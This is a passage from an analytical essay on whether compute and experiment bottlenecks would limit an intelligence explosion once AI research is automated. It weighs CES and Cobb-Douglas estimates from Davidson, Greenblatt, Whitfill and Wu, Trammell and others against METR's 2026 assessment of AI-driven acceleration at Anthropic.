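For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed at the effects of speed and headcount separately. They estimated that researchers who thought 30 times faster would make progress seven times faster, and that having 30 times as many of them would triple it again. They then cut the total to between about a quarter and 95% of its value because copies of one AI system may share blind spots, a reduction they describe as a wild guess. The tripling is generous by the post's standard, since with an exponent of 0.3, 30 times the headcount gives 2.8 times the labour, which at ρ = 0 makes progress only 1.7 times faster. The forecasting group has since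 grown more cautious about speed-ups before full automation. Largely for that reason, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did.

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding researchers can't produce unlimited useful labour. A fixed exponent, however harsh, implies that it can. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. He therefore proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up their work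 and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

A company at the ceiling would lose output if it lost researchers but gain nothing from having more, so the symmetry would break completely there. Trammell thinks the ceiling has rarely been the main constraint, so companies have usually been below it. He also expects it to jump once AI systems do the research, because new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and can share code and results immediately. Nobody knows whether the jump would be large enough for 200,000 researchers. But until recently, companies have had little reason to develop ways of coordinating far more researchers than they could hire.

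After the jump, researchers would have to keep raising the ceiling, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the usual models of an intelligence explosion still apply.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
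- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Historical estimates of the returns to AI research can't distinguish these cases. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent an explosion, and it wouldn't stop AI researchers from becoming more able or more varied in their thinking.

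His ceiling comes partly from coordination and partly from experiments having steps that must be done in order. These steps limit the benefit of faster thinking, the advantage Greenblatt's reply relies on. To researchers who think 50 times faster than people, a five-week training run would seem to last almost five years.

Slowing researchers down can affect a project much more than speeding them up by the same factor. Suppose a project spends 90% of its time on thinking and coding and 10% waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. If the staff think 50 times slower, the project takes about 45 times as long. If they think 50 times faster, it finishes only about 8.5 times faster, and even unlimited thinking speed could make it at most ten times faster. Real companies can run other experiments while they wait, or choose shorter ones, so the limit is less strict in practice.

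Davidson raised a similar possibility in his exchange with Greenblatt and noted that the growth of compute since AlexNet doesn't answer it, because the bottleneck is time rather than chips. He wasn't persuaded that it rules out a tenfold speed-up, and said that no other science has reached a point where more research effort stopped being worthwhile. A sceptic would also have to choose the limit carefully, so that going from the slow aliens to OpenAI brings a large gain but going from OpenAI to superintelligence brings a small one.

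## Is the scarce input compute, or large experiments?

The growth of compute since AlexNet counts against severe bottlenecks only if total compute is the input that matters. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson suggested that it may not be. The largest training runs have grown too, and researchers who want to know whether a method will help a huge model may have to test it on a fairly large one. The scarce input would then be near-frontier experiments, which Davidson defines as experiments that use 1% as much compute as the company's largest training run. The number a company can afford is

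E = 100 × total compute / compute of the largest run.

By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 would have been enough for at least 1,000 near-frontier experiments if final training runs took about a tenth of it. With 1,000 experiments a year, NormalCorp would have one experiment for every four researcher-years of work, and AutomatedCorp would have one for every 10,000.

Unlike compute, E hasn't grown by orders of magnitude. Davidson guesses that it has shrunk a little over the past decade, or perhaps held steady. He estimates that research labour has grown about a hundredfold, or about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. The CES function still gives plausible results when the ratio of the inputs changes tenfold. If the inputs are balanced today and ρ is −0.4, then 1% more labour a decade ago would have sped progress up by about 0.7%. With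 raw compute in place of E, the same formula gave an implausible 0.01% for 2012.

Greenblatt's point about budgets is also no longer convincing, because a company whose largest run keeps growing must buy more and more compute just to keep E constant. Compute's share of spending therefore needn't shrink as chips get cheaper.

Greenblatt noticed that the formula has another odd implication. If a company keeps doubling its staff, its chips and the size of its largest run together, E never changes, so extra researchers eventually add nothing, however many chips the company owns. He called this prediction "somewhat crazy". Davidson, who proposed this version of the bottleneck, thought the prediction could be true, because researchers may learn nothing about very large models from very small experiments and can improve an experiment's design only so far. But he agreed that these limits were unlikely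 to matter before progress was ten times faster.

### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Greenblatt's main answer is that results from small models partly carry over to large ones. The 1% in Davidson's definition is arbitrary, and a company that could learn as much from runs a hundred times smaller would have a hundred times as many useful experiments. AutomatedCorp's researchers would probably be better than NormalCorp's at this kind of extrapolation, though nobody has measured how much better.

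He also suggests that AutomatedCorp could target smaller training runs, such as 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). In his scenario, the company's AI researchers were trained with about 10^28 FLOP. If its chips run at 40% of their peak speed, the company has about 10^29 FLOP a year left over for research. That is enough for 1,000 near-frontier experiments if it targets training runs of 10^28 FLOP, or a million if it targets runs of 10^25.

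However, a model trained with 10^25 operations would be far worse than the existing AI researchers until algorithms became roughly a thousand times more efficient. Algorithms may be able to improve that much, since Greenblatt's figures imply that a human brain performs at most 10^24 operations in a lifetime. But an improvement found at the smaller scale might not help at the larger one, and some advances might never show up in small models.

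The main evidence for this last worry is Josephson's (2025) *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest piece for Epoch AI's newsletter. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted past advances in language models into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They then tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a tenth of the full model's size. For each method, they estimated how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without it.

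Three methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. They were layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range), rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and FlashAttention (a faster way to do one of the model's main calculations). Josephson contrasts this with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which gives a gain of 10-50x at large scale. He suggests that advances that depend on compute account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

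That contrast is between a measurement on one small model and a figure from the literature. The team didn't train the same methods at several scales, so they didn't measure how the transformer's advantage grows with size. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99% figure depends largely on a single invention. They also judged methods only by how well the model predicted text during initial training. They left out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where, as Josephson notes, researchers often run many experiments on smaller models.

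Small experiments may still be enough to discover a method that helps only at large scale. One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers tested it mostly on small models when it appeared in 2019, and its value became obvious only as models grew. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 31 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson says the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, so using them evidently didn't require the field's largest training run.

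Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which was a vast amount of compute by the standards of a few years ago. He thinks these mid-sized experiments are probably enough to identify promising methods without constant frontier runs.

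If he is right, AutomatedCorp is well equipped, since it could run about 20 week-long experiments on 100 chips for each of its AI researchers during the year. Greenblatt's argument from history holds if the smallest informative experiment has a fixed size, because the growth of compute has then made far more useful experiments possible. If that size is instead a fixed fraction of the largest run, the growth has made almost no difference to the number of useful experiments.

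### What the companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu modelled both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. Under this assumption, they can estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from how much compute per employee rises as compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

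With raw compute as the input, they estimate σ at 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if compute and labor are substitutes.

A near-frontier experiment, however, became more expensive relative to wages, because the largest runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. With these experiments as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. At zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would not increase progress. The data are poor, and allowing for that extends the margin of error to about 0.7, the figure Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing.

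The second estimate depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume. They had estimates of each company's training compute, but their only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu describe OpenAI's 2024 spending very differently, but the size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimate, because any constant ratio drops out of the calculation.

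E is a fixed multiple of the ratio of research compute to training compute. The calculation assumes this ratio is constant, so E never changes. The calculation is meant to show how companies trade experiments against staff, but only staff varies in it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

The raw-compute estimate is also questionable, because adding training compute to the regression moved σ from 2.58 to −0.10. If the model behind the estimate were right, σ shouldn't have changed much. Both models treat all labour as alike. Companies can't buy faster thinking, so we can't tell from their spending how well faster thinking, AutomatedCorp's main advantage, would replace compute.

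Fixed compute could prevent an explosion even at σ = 1, where it imposes no ceiling. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made this case for Epoch AI with growth rates from the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so the returns to research are

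r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

So doubling both inputs would not quite double software efficiency. Automation with fixed chips raises only labour, which has a weight of one third, so returns fall to about 0.32, well below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill also give higher estimates based on counts of published papers. The central values of these are above the threshold, but dividing them by three brings them below it too. Ho and Whitfill consider all these numbers shaky, partly because AI companies also benefit from research done elsewhere.

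The threefold cut assumes that better software reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments. If it reduces both equally, as a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's results suggested, Ho and Whitfill's figure goes back to 0.96, just short of the threshold. Other commenters doubted that the two would fall together, since experiments mostly involve training models and AI labour mostly involves running them.

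If the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, reducing the compute each experiment needs doesn't relieve the shortage. The same improvement makes the largest run more powerful, which raises the standard for what counts as near the frontier. A company could avoid this by no longer advancing its largest run, which is in effect what Greenblatt proposes with his target of 10^25.

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from such data and would now learn more from experiments. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group discovers. Another would test how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. They also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. They admit that testing methods at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can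 afford.

### Evidence from 2026

Whitfill's later judgement is more cautious. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he and Tom Cunningham list a shortage of experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, Greenblatt gives a formula for the role of experiments. He guesses that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour means how fast a company's staff work. He is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible.

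The formula gives a rough check on his guess that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster. Ignoring quality, AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much labour as NormalCorp, and 162^0.55 is about 16. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 give about 5 and 35. His guess is consistent with these results, but so are much lower numbers. He also trusts the formula only for changes of less than 30x.

Greenblatt describes his formula as basically a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which has somewhat different constants. He says that in their model staff must work about 8 times faster before overall AI progress doubles, compared with about 5.3 times in his. If the rest of his calculation stays the same, using 8 gives an exponent of 0.44 and makes AutomatedCorp about 9 times faster than NormalCorp.

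METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct observation. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

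This is more than Greenblatt had expected. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), he estimated that AI tools made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, partly because experiments also need compute. His forecast for the year was 1.15 to 1.3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

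METR's finding can't isolate the effect of labour, because nobody held Anthropic's compute fixed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic could also have expanded its experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI's share of the acceleration is then less than half. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer: if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than data on its actual compute use.

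Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence here, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The size of the acceleration isn't enough to infer ρ either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate, with modelling help from Greenblatt. Growing training compute also improves models, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software progress to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's figures are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises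 the estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Her method assumes the absence of the very bottleneck in dispute. Using the CES function instead, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute, the labour required before any allowance for harder ideas is:

| Pace of software progress | Labour needed at ρ = 0 | Labour needed at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 5x |
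| 2.5x | 6x | 11x |
| 3x | 9x | 22x |

A sceptic who believes that progress can never run six times faster can therefore accept METR's result and conclude that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers more than Cotra thinks. Cotra mentions that Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. If those reports are accurate, software progress would be 3.5 times faster at ρ = 0 and 2.6 times faster at ρ = −0.4, a difference too small to detect with METR's estimate.
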